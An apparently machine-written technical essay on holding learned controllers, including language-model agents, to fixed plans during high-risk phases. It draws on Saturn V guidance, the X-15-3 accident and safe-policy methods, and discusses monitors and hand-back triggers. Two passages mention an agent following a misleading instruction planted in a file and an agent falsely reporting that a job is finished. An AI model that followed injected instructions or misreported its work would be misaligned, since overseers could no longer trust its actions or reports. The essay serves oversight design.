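# Holding a learned AI controller to a fixed plan during high-risk phases, and recording deviations for later correction

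## What it means to fix a controller's behaviour for one phase

A controller is the part of a machine or program that chooses its next action. Most controllers continually revise their choices based on measurements. For one dangerous phase of some tasks, engineers instead write the actions down beforehand, have the controller carry them out as written, record how far the system drifts, and correct the drift once the danger has passed. The Saturn V, the three-stage NASA rocket that flew from 1967 to 1973 and sent the Apollo crews to the Moon, climbed through the atmosphere this way. Engineers can now do the same with *learned controllers*, whose choice of action comes from training. Examples include a neural network that moves a robot arm and a language-model agent that operates a company's computers. The rocket is the easier case to start from because engineers wrote every equation in it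 by hand and recorded their reasons.

### The first stage of the Saturn V

A typical Saturn V rose vertically for about 12 seconds and then began to tilt. For the rest of first-stage flight, it followed a tilt program that engineers had calculated before launch and did not use the steering equations, as the NASA engineer Horn explains in *The Iterative Guidance Law for Saturn*. The guidance computer stored the pitch and roll commands, which depended only on time, according to Haeussermann (1965) in *Guidance and Control of Saturn Launch Vehicles*. The commands therefore stayed the same even if wind pushed the rocket off its intended path.

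The tilt program was a *fixed plan*, which is a set of actions or a table of commands that someone chooses before a phase begins and the system follows during it. Carrying out such actions without revising them based on measurements is *open-loop* operation. In *closed-loop* operation, the controller chooses each action based on its measurements so far.

The rocket flew open loop because of the load the air put on it. The sideways load on a rocket grows with the product of dynamic pressure (½ρv², where ρ is the density of the air and v the speed) and angle of attack (the angle between the rocket's long axis and the oncoming air). Dynamic pressure on a Saturn V peaked at about 77 seconds, some 12 km up. Haeussermann gives 10 degrees as the safety limit for the angle of attack. The tilt program therefore started the turn with a small kick, between 12 and 35 seconds, and then let gravity curve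 the path while the engines pushed along the direction of motion, which kept the angle of attack near zero.

If a gust carries the rocket off its path, the computer can steer it back only by pointing some of the thrust across the direction of motion. This turns the nose out of the wind at high speed in thick air, which can break up the rocket. Spencer (1999), in *Re: Apollo: NOVA booster*, a post to a newsgroup on space history, adds that winds did cause trajectory errors, but these never grew too large for the second stage to correct.

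The passage through dense air is a *high-risk phase*, a bounded part of a task in which a wrong action can cause irreversible loss. A *deviation* is the difference between the state expected under the plan at a given moment and the state the system actually reached. A system's *correction capacity* is the largest deviation it can still correct after the phase ends. The Saturn V's path error could be left uncorrected for a while because it stayed within the correction capacity of the upper stages, whereas a broken airframe could not have been repaired.

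A controller can keep track of an error without steering to correct it. From lift-off onwards, the computer calculated position and velocity from its accelerometers, and Horn notes that it did so in the first stage for the benefit of the guided flight that came later. This running estimate is a minimal form of *deviation log*, the record of deviations and of what the system knew and commanded when they arose. It was sufficient because the upper-stage equations needed only the present position and velocity. Horn lists independence from past flight history among the properties of an ideal guidance method, but many tasks lack that property. For example, someone repairing a half-finished change to a database needs to know which steps ran, and in what order.

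The open-loop period continued after the first stage separated. Boeing's *Saturn V Launch Vehicle Guidance Equations, SA-504* (1967) gives a typical sequence of events in which the tilting stops at 153 seconds and the first stage separates at about 159. The rocket drops its escape tower, a small rocket for pulling the crew clear in an emergency, at about 195 seconds, and closed-loop guidance starts at 200. The rocket reaches orbit at about 658 seconds, so the fixed plan covers roughly the first three-tenths of the powered ascent. The *hand-back*, at 200 seconds, is the return of authority to the adaptive controller. *Authority* here means the range of actions that a controller can bring about, rather than only propose. The closed-loop steering equations had no authority until the hand-back. The *monitor* is the component that determines which controller has authority at each moment. On the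 Saturn V, it was the flight program's mode logic, which changed modes in response to signals such as lift-off, engine cutoff and the loss of the tower.

### Guidance and control

Only guidance ran open loop during the first-stage flight, while control ran closed loop from lift-off to orbit. Haeussermann divides the job of directing a rocket into three parts: navigation determines where the vehicle is and how fast it is moving, guidance computes the manoeuvres that will reach the goal, and control executes them by keeping the rocket pointed in the direction set by guidance.

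The control law was short. Haeussermann (1970), in *Description and Performance of the Saturn Launch Vehicle's Navigation, Guidance, and Control*, gives it in a form that reduces, without an optional accelerometer term, to

β = a₀·e + a₁·r

where β is the angle to which the engines swivel, e is the difference between the commanded and the actual direction of the rocket, and r is the rate at which the rocket is turning. The numbers a₀ and a₁ are gains. For the first 105 seconds a₀ was 0.9, so a rocket that pointed one degree away from its command, and was not turning, swivelled its engines by 0.9 degrees. The gain dropped to 0.45 at 105 seconds and to 0.32 at 130, because the vehicle's behaviour changed as it burned propellant.

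The rocket needed this loop because it was aerodynamically unstable for nearly all of its flight through the atmosphere, so a small tilt away from the airflow would have grown by itself. If the plan had fixed the engine angles instead of the pointing direction, the vehicle would have been lost within seconds of the first disturbance. Fixing a controller's behaviour therefore always involves choosing which layer to fix. On the Saturn V, the open-loop layer was safe only because there was a closed-loop layer underneath it.

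### The upper stages and the second freeze

Above the dense air the loads disappeared, so there was no longer a reason to ignore the path. By then the rocket could be some way from its planned position. Haeussermann explains in the 1965 paper that steering back to the original trajectory would have wasted fuel, so about once a second the computer calculated a new best trajectory from the rocket's current position.

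For a flat Earth with uniform gravity, the thrust angle χ that uses the least propellant satisfies tan χ = A + Bt. The angles in an ascent to orbit are small, so the method used the approximation χ = A + Bt. The computer calculated A and B from the current position and velocity, the position and velocity required at engine cutoff, and the performance of the engines. The error from assuming a flat Earth shrank each time the computer repeated the calculation, because the remaining arc was shorter. Horn estimates that the method reduced payload by about 0.02% compared with a full optimisation, which was too slow for the onboard computer.

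This scheme has a weakness near the end of the burn, when correcting even a small position error requires a large acceleration. To remove a position error d in the remaining time T with a constant sideways acceleration, the rocket needs an acceleration of 2d/T². An error of 100 metres requires 0.02 m/s² when 100 seconds remain, but 8 m/s², nearly the acceleration of gravity, when 5 seconds remain. The acceleration needed to correct a velocity error grows more slowly, as 1/T. Horn found the same pattern in the full equations. Early in guided flight, a 5-second lag between measurement and command caused no error, but close to cutoff the equations could produce a violent command in response to a trivial error or measurement noise.

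One remedy Horn describes is to halt the steering computation at a set time before cutoff, for instance 20 seconds, and fly the rest open loop. He thought it better to hold the time-to-go at a minimum value in the equations and keep guiding. By 1970 the Saturn V program stopped the steering computation in two steps. About 46 seconds before cutoff it dropped the altitude requirement, which the rocket would already have met, along with the turning term B. About 8 seconds before cutoff it froze the commanded angles. The timing of the cutoff remained closed loop throughout. In Boeing's equations, a faster routine keeps recalculating the shutdown time from the accelerometers while the steering angles stay frozen.

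The ascent thus used open-loop guidance at the start and end, and closed-loop guidance in between. Guidance was frozen in thick air because the rocket could not have survived the correction, even though it would have been accurate. It was frozen again near cutoff because the equations were no longer producing sensible corrections, although the rocket could have survived a moderate one. Anyone who proposes to freeze a controller should be able to say which problem they are dealing with, because better equations might solve the second, but even perfect ones would not solve the first.

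NASA still divides an ascent this way. *Guidance Modifications and Enhancements for Space Launch System Block-1* (Hawkins and Ahmad, 2020) describes how NASA's current Moon rocket, the Space Launch System, follows a stored table of attitude and throttle settings while the solid boosters burn, then switches to Powered Explicit Guidance, an algorithm descended from the Saturn method. The first flight, Artemis I, used open-loop guidance until booster separation, as planned, an engineer told NASASpaceflight (*NASA flight software for SLS navigates through clean first launch*, 2023). Draper, an engineering company that worked on the flight software, says the closed-loop algorithm also steered the crewed Artemis II launch during the part of the climb outside the atmosphere. Computers had become far more powerful since the Saturn rockets, so limited computing power was probably not the reason the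 first stage stayed open loop.

### Four things an engineer can fix

In 1970 Haeussermann remarked that the technology of the time handled each flight phase with preprogrammed modes, and that self-adapting or learning methods were foreseeable in future systems. Now that those methods exist, "fixing" a learned controller's behaviour for a phase can mean fixing its actions, its policy, its range of allowed actions or its fallback, and these give very different assurances.

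A controller's history, h(t), is everything it has measured or read up to time t, and a(t) is the action it then takes. A learned controller computes a(t) = π(h(t); θ), where π is its policy, the rule that turns histories into actions, and θ is its weights, the numbers that training has set.

*Fixing the actions* replaces this expression with a(t) = p(t), where p is a list that someone settled before the phase began, so the actions no longer depend on the history. Only this is a fixed plan in the full sense. A reviewer can read the whole list in advance, test it in simulation and object to specific entries.

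Fixed plans can still use a few measurements. The Space Launch System looks up its commands by altitude gained since launch, so a slow rocket reaches each row of the table later. The Saturn V used elapsed time instead, but it also had a prepared response to the loss of a first-stage engine. For a failure at 45 seconds, Boeing's schedule has the rocket hold its pitch angle for 13 seconds and then resume the tilt program where it left off. These still count as fixed plans because the measurement only selects among commands that engineers wrote beforehand. The rocket remained open loop with respect to its trajectory error. When people call a system open loop, it helps to ask which errors they mean.

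*Fixing the policy* means freezing the weights θ, so that the controller learns nothing new during the phase. This is useful because the controller that enters the phase is the same one its developers tested. But a(t) still depends on h(t), so a new input can produce an action that nobody has seen before. The Saturn V's control loop had a frozen policy in this sense. Before launch, engineers chose the gains and the times at which they would change, but the engines still moved in response to every disturbance. A reader can work out how a three-term formula will respond to any input, but nobody can do this for a large neural network. For an agent built on a language model, the history also includes web pages, error messages and its own earlier output. If such an agent reads a misleading instruction in a file halfway through a high-risk phase, frozen weights do not stop it from following that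 instruction. Most deployed models already run with frozen weights, so a promise to freeze them for one phase often adds nothing.

*Fixing the range* lets the controller choose, but only from a set of allowed actions, A(t). Boeing's equations let the commanded direction change by at most one degree per second in pitch and yaw, and by at most 45 degrees in yaw overall. For a learned controller, the limit could be a speed cap on a robot arm or a list of commands that a software agent may run. This range is the controller's authority, in the terms used above. It limits how bad any single action can be, but a sequence of permitted actions can still add up to a bad outcome. The smaller the set, the closer this comes to a fixed plan, and if A(t) contains only one action at each moment, it is a fixed plan.

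*Fixing the fallback* determines what happens when the learned controller may not act. A simpler controller, the *fallback controller*, then takes over. Powered Explicit Guidance, which does not learn, also needs a fallback because it computes its answer in repeated passes that may not converge. If it had failed to converge within 10 passes on Artemis I, the rocket would have held its current attitude. Hawkins and Ahmad point out that this can stress the vehicle because the commanded turning rate drops to zero at once. For Artemis II, they planned to keep following the last good solution instead. In a simulation that withheld new solutions for a large part of the flight, the rocket missed its target apogee, the highest point of the orbit, by 1.13 nautical miles, compared with 0.72 in the normal run. A fallback therefore needs careful design, and fixing it does not determine what the main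 controller does while it still has authority.

### Learned controllers that already run open loop

Robotics researchers already run learned controllers open loop for short stretches, usually to improve performance. In this technique, called *action chunking*, the policy predicts a sequence of actions, or chunk, and the robot executes some of them before the policy receives a new observation. The same trained network can run open or closed loop without any change to its weights. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) analyses the closed-loop case, in which the robot executes only the first action of each chunk before the policy predicts a new one.

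An action chunk becomes a fixed plan if it covers the whole high-risk phase. If the phase outlasts the chunk, the policy chooses new actions partway through, based on inputs that no reviewer has seen. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) defines an operation that could produce a long enough chunk. It takes a policy π, a model g of how the world responds and a length ℓ, runs the policy closed loop inside the model for ℓ steps, and outputs the resulting actions for open-loop use. If ℓ is as long as the phase, the result is a plan that people can check before anything moves, though its quality is limited by the accuracy of g.

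The paper's argument that chunking limits accumulating error depends on the system being open-loop stable, meaning that if two runs start from slightly different states and receive the same actions, the gap between them shrinks geometrically. The Saturn V's attitude was not open-loop stable, so its control loop had to stay closed.

Open-loop execution also has drawbacks in robotics. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) reports that long open-loop stretches limit a policy's ability to correct errors, and mainly help policies with a short memory imitate demonstrators whose actions depended on earlier events. Once the policies had a long enough memory, those that replanned most often performed best.

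Despite that result, a learned controller may not be safest when it reacts to everything. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, injected a small error into a policy's action at each state and then either replayed the rest of the chunk or let the policy replan. Neither choice reliably shrank the error, and where replaying made it grow, replanning rarely led to clear recovery. The Saturn V's attitude loop reduced errors because engineers had chosen its gains for that purpose. Training a policy only to imitate demonstrations does not ensure that it will reduce errors, so Goyal suggests that developers train for this explicitly by exposing the policy to the deviations from which it will have to recover.

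## Deciding whether a fixed plan is better than adapting

A controller that follows a fixed plan lets errors build up, while one that adapts can make an irrecoverable error at any step. The fixed plan is better when drift is less likely to exceed the correction capacity than the adaptive controller is to make an irrecoverable error during the phase. Engineers can often roughly estimate both probabilities, and the answer depends heavily on how the system responds to an uncorrected error.

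### A worked example

Let x(t) be the deviation at step t, and suppose that without correction it follows the rule

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + w(t)

The term w(t) is a new disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The disturbances are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. An existing error fades if a is below 1, stays the same if a equals 1, and grows if a is above 1.

Each later step multiplies a disturbance by a, so a phase that starts with no deviation ends with

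x(T) = w(T−1) + a·w(T−2) + … + a^(T−1)·w(0)

The variances of independent terms add up, so the variance of x(T) is s²(1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2T−2)). This is a geometric series, and its sum is

s²(a^(2T) − 1)/(a² − 1)

or T·s² when a = 1. Since x(T) is also normal, its standard deviation is all anyone needs to work out how often it ends up beyond the correction capacity.

For a phase of 25 steps with s = 1 and a correction capacity of 15, the standard deviation of the drift at the end is √25 = 5 if a = 1. The capacity is then three standard deviations, and the drift exceeds it about 0.27% of the time. If the learned controller makes a fatal error with probability q on each step, it survives the phase with probability (1 − q)^25. The two risks are equal when 1 − (1 − q)^25 = 0.0027, which gives q ≈ 0.000108. The plan is therefore safer if the learned controller's fatal error rate exceeds about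 1 in 9,000 steps.

If a = 1.1, so an error grows by 10% per step, the standard deviation at the end is 23.5 and the plan fails about 52% of the time. The learned controller is then the better choice unless it makes a fatal error in about 3% of steps or more. Because this small change in a shifts the break-even rate by a factor of about 270, it is worth measuring a before debating how reliable the learned controller is.

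| a | Steps | Standard deviation of final drift | Chance that the plan fails | Break-even fatal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25 | 2.3 | under 1 in 10 billion | negligible |
| 1 | 25 | 5 | 0.27% | 1 in 9,000 steps |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 13% | 1 in 700 steps |
| 1.1 | 10 | 5.2 | 0.4% | 1 in 2,400 steps |
| 1.1 | 25 | 23.5 | 52% | 1 in 34 steps |

### The assumptions behind these numbers

The comparison treats both failures as equally bad. If they are not, each probability should be multiplied by the loss that failure would cause. On a rocket, too much drift may make the mission fail, while a broken airframe may kill the crew. If the fatal error is ten times as bad, the break-even rate in the a = 1 example falls to about 1 in 93,000 steps, which favours the plan. A plan can also have drawbacks when nothing goes wrong. For example, a language-model agent that cannot revise its steps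 may leave its task unfinished.

The example also assumes that adaptation removes all drift unless it destroys the system, which favors the learned controller. In Goyal's experiments on robot policies, replanning rarely led to a clear recovery, which suggests that some learned controllers will leave much of the drift in place. The comparison should therefore count the chance that this remaining drift exceeds the correction capacity against the learned controller.

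Assuming that disturbances average out makes the fixed plan look safer than it is. A steady wind that the forecast missed pushes in the same direction at every step. With a = 1 and a constant push of 0.4 per step, less than half the size of the random noise, the expected drift after 25 steps is 10. That leaves a margin of only one standard deviation, so the plan fails about 16% of the time instead of 0.27%.

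The value of a should account for all feedback that stays on during the phase. Suppose a simple fixed rule removes 0.3 of the deviation at each step. A system with a = 1.1 then behaves like one with a = 0.8, and the standard deviation of its drift never exceeds 1.7. The Saturn V's attitude loop corrected deviations in this way while the rocket followed its fixed tilt program. In practice, a simple feedback loop can therefore usually run under a fixed plan, and this combination may work better than either a learned controller or a plan with no feedback.

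Finally, q is much harder to estimate than a and s. Testers can measure how fast errors grow and how large the disturbances are from ordinary runs, even without accidents. But they can estimate the fatal error rate only from fatal errors or a long record without any. If a controller completes n independent steps without a fatal error, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that it is below 1 in 9,000, testers need about 28,000 steps without a fatal error, or 1,100 runs through the whole phase, under conditions that resemble the real ones. Until they have that record, they may have good reason to prefer the plan even if the learned controller is better.

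### The comparison on simulated rockets

In *Ascent Guidance Comparisons*, Hanson, Shrader and Cruzen (1995) tested open-loop and closed-loop guidance on the same simulated rockets at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Their results show how much a rocket gains by correcting its path in dense air, and what can go wrong with such corrections. None of the schemes learned from data, and the paper lists neural networks among the options not studied, so the results don't cover errors that come from training.

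The study used four candidate vehicles. The largest, the Early Heavy Lift Launch Vehicle, weighed about 2,100 tonnes at lift-off and had two of the Space Shuttle's solid boosters. NLS2 weighed 921 tonnes and had six liquid engines. NLS2 with one engine dead at lift-off counted as a separate vehicle because its best trajectory was so different from that of the intact NLS2. The smallest was NLS3 with an upper stage, at 218 tonnes.

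The reference case resembled the Saturn V. The rocket followed a stored table of commands that kept the angle of attack near zero through the dense air. Closed-loop guidance took over at 140 seconds, or at 121 seconds on the heavy-lift vehicle. Researchers compared this approach with several ways of responding sooner.

The boldest scheme used closed-loop guidance from lift-off. The computer optimised the whole trajectory before launch, then improved it by one step every second using the rocket's latest position and velocity. In a simulation of the engine-out vehicle with abnormal thrust, this gained 13 kg over open-loop guidance, on a vehicle that weighed about 95 tonnes at engine cutoff.

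When the wind differed from the forecast, the same scheme commanded large angles of attack where the air loads were greatest, because it had optimised the path for the forecast wind. In one case the angle reached 6 degrees near maximum dynamic pressure, far more than an open-loop rocket experienced in the same wind. Hanson and colleagues point out that measuring the wind on the way up would not have fixed this, because measurements of the winds a rocket has already met do not reveal the winds above it.

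Adding load relief, a control mode that reduces the air loads, brought the loads back to a reasonable level, but the rocket then delivered 44 kg less than an open-loop rocket with load relief. Using the winds measured on launch day gave the closed-loop scheme no advantage either, because engineers can use the same measurements to generate the open-loop table.

The 13 kg and 44 kg figures each come from a single simulated case, so they should not be read as averages. The 6-degree result deserves more weight because it has a clear mechanism. Even a controller that reacts to everything it has measured can do badly if those measurements do not predict the dangerous variable ahead of it.

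Two intermediate schemes also failed to help. One added the atmosphere to the standard steering equations but brought no improvement at any release time between 30 and 170 seconds. The other stored the best trajectories for high and low thrust and moved between them according to the measured speed. It delivered 2 to 216 pounds less than releasing the ordinary closed-loop guidance at 100 seconds, probably because its model was too coarse.

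### Handing back sooner

Releasing the ordinary closed-loop guidance earlier improved payload. Hanson and colleagues compared several release times, limiting the guidance commands to keep the loads acceptable. The table below shows their results converted to kilograms of mass gained at engine cutoff over the reference case. The last column gives the gains when an optimiser also improved the open-loop part, letting the rocket fly at a small angle of attack wherever the structure could withstand the load.

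| Vehicle | Release at 100 s | Release at 70 s (86 s with engine out) | Optimised open-loop table, then release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-lift | 337 | 748 | 809 |
| NLS2 | 329 | 593 | 1,500 |
| NLS2, one engine out | 502 | 583 | 572 |
| NLS3 with upper stage | 7 | not run | 17 |

The paper's text gives the heavy-lift vehicle's 70-second release a gain of 1,784 pounds (809 kg). Its results table lists that gain for the optimised open-loop run, and lists 1,648 pounds (748 kg) for the 70-second release.

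This evidence supports adapting, but only after the period of greatest risk. All the early releases came after maximum dynamic pressure, or close to it on NLS3, so they shortened the fixed phase without removing it. They also raised the loads during closed-loop flight. Hanson and colleagues measured load as dynamic pressure multiplied by the angle of attack or by its sideways counterpart. On the engine-out vehicle, the closed-loop peak rose from 683 to 5,127 pound-degrees per square foot, which they judged to be within the vehicle's limits.

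Much of the benefit also came from replacing a mediocre plan. The reference table kept the angle of attack near zero long after the rocket could have tolerated more, so almost any scheme that stopped following it early would have gained something. With an optimised table, the open-loop rocket matched or beat the early releases on every vehicle except the engine-out one, where it fell 11 kg short. The quality of a fixed plan is therefore worth checking before rejecting the approach.

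To test the schemes under unexpected conditions, Hanson and colleagues then added *dispersions*, meaning departures from expected values, to the simulations without programming them into the guidance. They varied the thrust, fuel efficiency and alignment of the engines, the aerodynamics, the mass and centre of gravity, the air temperature and the steering accuracy. Most variations were three standard deviations in each direction. The winds included extremes from four directions and cases from a set of 336 severe profiles. They simulated each dispersion separately and combined the effects by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

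The choice of scheme made little difference. On the engine-out vehicle, all five schemes in the comparison had a combined mass shortfall between 3,114 and 3,182 pounds. The main exception was the scheme with stored high-thrust and low-thrust trajectories, which had a shortfall of 9,796 pounds on the heavy-lift vehicle, while the others were near 7,500. The comparison did not include the scheme that ran closed loop from lift-off, so its behaviour across the full range of surprises remains unknown.

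They also compared ways of indexing the table of commands. On the engine-out vehicle, redesigning the table for a severe headwind instead of an average wind changed the propellant left at cutoff by 2,251 pounds with commands indexed by time, 1,890 pounds with velocity and 1,719 pounds with altitude. In further tests with other winds, velocity and altitude gave nearly identical results, with velocity slightly ahead. If a rocket is slower than planned, a table indexed by altitude or speed, like the Space Launch System's, delays each command until the rocket reaches the altitude or speed set for it. A fixed plan can therefore handle some surprises if its commands depend on progress through the task rather than on elapsed time.

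Braun, Putnam and colleagues (2013) similarly write in *Advances in Inertial Guidance Technology for Aerospace Systems* that open-loop guidance is often simpler and easier to test, while closed-loop guidance is usually more accurate but significantly more complex. On these rockets, the extra accuracy had little value during the high-risk phase because the later stages could correct the drift.

### The X-15-3 accident

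Hanson and colleagues used simulations, but there is also a flight record of an adaptive controller operating in dangerous conditions. The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968, dropping it from a B-52 bomber at about 45,000 feet. The third of the three X-15s built, the X-15-3, carried an adaptive control system called the MH-96.

The pilot's stick commanded a rate of turn. The MH-96 compared this with the actual rate, multiplied the difference by a gain and used the result to move the control surfaces. A single gain could not suit both dense air and near-vacuum, so the system kept adjusting it. It raised the gain until the surfaces began to oscillate slightly, a sign that the aircraft was close to instability, and then held the oscillation below a set size. This is a much narrower kind of adaptation than a neural network's, because the structure of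 the controller was fixed and only its gains changed.

According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the system flew 65 times and gave the pilot nearly the same response in almost all aerodynamic conditions. Its designers did not need accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics beforehand. The report also lists two weaknesses. Pilot commands and spurious inputs could lower the gain at bad moments, and the gain sometimes exceeded the stable range, which led to growing motions of the aircraft.

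*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs Major Michael Adams's high-altitude research flight in the X-15-3 on 15 November 1967. One minute after launch, the motor of a wingtip experiment began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Warning lights came on for the flight computer and instruments. Adams continued with the planned manoeuvres and rolled further than intended in one of them. The nose began to drift slowly to the right.

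Near the top of the climb, at about 261,000 feet, his responses suggest that he read a two-mode display as if it were in the other mode. He also changed to direct control of the small rockets that point the aircraft in thin air, but apparently forgot the required step of switching off the MH-96. Just under four minutes after launch, he reported a spin.

The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns and entered an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a *limit cycle*, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth between their limits at full speed. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that, and Adams died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the first and only aerospace accident to kill crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

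Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from these oscillations destroyed the aircraft. The system already had a known tendency to oscillate when its gain was at or near the maximum. However, they attribute the accident only partly to the controller. The electrical fault started the sequence. Ground control could probably have saved the flight by ending the mission when the warnings appeared, and switching off the MH-96 would probably have prevented the oscillations. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise traces the loss to electrical, control and instrument failures and their effect on the pilot's decisions.

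In an earlier study, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky attribute more of the loss of control itself to the adaptive controller. They simulated the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the surfaces that control pitch and roll. Their model of the MH-96 could not adjust enough, and the simulated aircraft drifted, spun and dived. A modern adaptive controller with a mathematical proof of stability recovered from the same fault. They also claim that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller.

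That claim goes well beyond what the simulation shows. Dydek and colleagues wrote that recorded data from the crash flight was unavailable, and they relied partly on a transcript of the radio conversation. Orr and colleagues later worked from reconstructed flight data. The simulated aircraft also never came out of its spin, but the real one did. Dydek and colleagues do show convincingly that a better adaptive controller can handle a fault of the kind its designers specified.

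X-15-3 is weak evidence for a fixed plan in the strict sense. NASA found that the aircraft, in its original configuration at about Mach 3 and high angles of attack, was uncontrollable without automatic damping, so a preset list of control-surface positions would have failed quickly. The realistic alternative was the system on the other two X-15s, in which the pilot selected from set gains. X-15-3's record is short even for that comparison, since one loss in 65 flights is compatible with a true loss rate from about 1 in 2,600 to 1 in 12 per flight, at 95% confidence. That range does not include the uncertainty about how much of the loss to attribute to the controller.

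### Falling back on a known policy where data are thin

Most new learned controllers have less of a track record than the MH-96. Machine learning researchers have formalised one response, which is to keep using a policy with a known record, the *baseline*, until the data justify switching to another.

In a *bandit problem*, a learner repeatedly chooses between options whose average rewards it does not know. In a *conservative bandit*, one option is a default with a known average reward of μ per round. With high probability, the learner's total reward after t rounds must be at least (1 − α)μt for every t, where μt is what the default alone would have earned on average and α is the fraction by which the learner may fall short. Before trying a new option, the learner assumes it will give the lowest reward consistent with its data. If the total could then fall below the requirement, the learner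 plays the default instead.

Suppose the default earns 0.9 per round, the permitted shortfall is 10%, and a new option might earn nothing. After n rounds of the default, the learner has earned 0.9n. After one experiment, it must still have at least 0.81(n + 1), so it needs at least nine rounds of the default before it can experiment once.

This method works because ordinary losses can be made up. If the new option could lose 10,000 units, the learner would first have to play about 111,000 default rounds. If the loss would end the task for good, no number of default rounds is enough, so the rule never allows the experiment. A conservative bandit therefore follows the baseline throughout a high-risk phase and has to gather its evidence in simulation or in safer parts of the task.

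*Safe policy improvement* applies the same caution to existing records. The learner uses data from the baseline's past operation to look for a better policy, with a high probability that the result is not much worse than the baseline. In a method called *baseline bootstrapping*, the learner counts how often each action appears in each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probability of choosing that action in that state. The learner may redistribute probability only among actions with enough data.

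For example, suppose that in some state the baseline chooses action A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%, and the records contain 700 uses of A, 200 of B and 3 of C. If the threshold is 100 uses, C keeps its 10% no matter how good its three results looked. The other 90% goes to whichever of A and B has the better estimated outcome.

The right threshold depends on what the data have to establish. A few hundred uses may be enough to compare average performance, but they provide almost no evidence about a fatal error rate of 1 in 9,000, for which the earlier estimate was about 28,000 clean steps. Neural controllers also hardly ever meet exactly the same state twice, so their developers must decide which states are similar enough to count together. Grouping them too broadly can make developers think they have enough data when they don't.

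Neither method helps if the baseline is bad, because staying close to a plan that fails 52% of the time is not safe. The baseline has to pass the drift test before either method can help.

### When adapting is better

A growing error is the clearest reason to reject a fixed plan. If an uncorrected error grows by a factor of a = 1.1 each step, it doubles in about seven steps, and a larger correction capacity adds little time before the error becomes too large to correct. Such a system needs feedback, though not necessarily from a learned controller. A learned controller becomes the natural choice when nobody can write a simple loop that stabilises the system.

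Unforeseen faults are another reason to adapt, because a plan can only include branches for failures that its designers anticipated. Hanson and colleagues note that each Space Shuttle flight required separate trajectories for returning to the launch site under different conditions, which took many hours of work. A closed-loop system could instead calculate a trajectory after the fault. In the worked example with a = 1, a fault that pushes the system 1 unit in the same direction at each step makes the fixed plan fail about 98% of the time.

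Still, a fault can also make the learned controller worse, because it moves the system away from the conditions in which the controller was trained. The modern controller in the simulations by Dydek and colleagues had no information about how much control effectiveness it would lose, but its designers had accounted for a possible loss and for how far the control surfaces could move. The argument for adapting is therefore strongest when engineers know the kind of fault but not its size. For a new kind of fault, they may have no good estimate of the risk of adapting or of keeping to the plan.

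Adaptation can also hide a fault. NASA reports that X-15 pilots generally did not notice electronic component failures in flight, partly because the adaptive gain compensated for them. This kept the aircraft flying well, but a pilot unaware of a failure would not know to turn back.

Long phases also favour adapting. When a = 1, extending the phase from 25 to 100 steps raises the plan's risk from 0.27% to 13%. The same extension raises the risk of a learned controller with a fatal error rate of 1 in 9,000 per step from 0.27% to only about 1.1%, because its risk grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Even with a = 1.1, cutting the phase from 25 steps to 10 reduces the plan's risk from 52% to 0.4%, so a fixed plan that is far too risky for a broadly defined phase may be the safer choice if the phase is defined more narrowly.

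## Marking where the high-risk phase begins and ends

Defining the phase narrowly helps only if the restriction starts and stops at the right moments. The monitor switches modes when it detects a *trigger*, which can be a clock time, a measured state or a confirmed event.

### Clock times, measurements and events

Schiaparelli, a test lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to Mars in 2016, used all three within a few minutes. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), ESA's report on the loss of the lander, describes the sequence. The lander deployed its parachute when it measured a set level of deceleration. A timer dropped the front heat shield 40 seconds later. The radar came on 15 seconds after the lander confirmed that the shield had separated. The lander was then to release the parachute when its calculated altitude fell below a limit.

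A clock trigger is easy to check in advance, and a faulty sensor cannot set it off. But it fires at the wrong point when the system runs ahead of or behind schedule. A rocket with weak engines, for example, is still in dense air when the timer ends the high-risk phase. Engineers can reduce this problem within a phase by indexing the command table to speed or altitude instead of time.

A measured state follows the system's actual progress, but it depends on the sensor and on every calculation between the sensor and the trigger. For example, a lander's radar measures distance along its beam, so the software needs the lander's tilt to convert that distance into altitude. If the tilt estimate is wrong, the altitude is wrong even when the radar works perfectly.

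A confirmed event, such as a leg touching the ground, seems to be the most direct evidence that a high-risk phase has begun or ended. But something else can produce the same signal, the signal may never arrive, or a program may store an old signal and act on it later. One partial remedy is to combine triggers, for instance by accepting a touchdown signal only within the period when a landing is possible.

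### Why ending the phase takes more evidence than starting it

If the monitor starts the fixed plan when there is no danger, the system usually just loses some performance. If the monitor ends the plan too early, the learned controller regains control while the system is still in danger. Starting the plan too late is equally dangerous.

Suppose that leaving the controller free during the danger does 1,000 times as much harm as restricting it needlessly. If p is the probability that the danger is present, the expected harm is 1 − p with restriction and 1,000p without it. Restriction is better whenever p is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

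Suppose a sensor gives the right answer 99% of the time, whether or not there is danger. If p is 1 in 10,000 before the phase, a single warning raises it to about 1%, which is ten times the level that justifies restriction and so is enough to start the plan. Near the expected end, when p might be 50%, a single all-clear lowers it only to 1%, which is still ten times too high to end the phase. A second all-clear from an independent sensor lowers it to about 0.01%, and the monitor can then end the phase.

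The second sensor helps only if it fails for different reasons from the first. Two identical sensors on the same shaking structure may fail together. A language-model agent's own report that a job has finished is not independent confirmation, because the same misleading error message could cause both a bad action and a false report.

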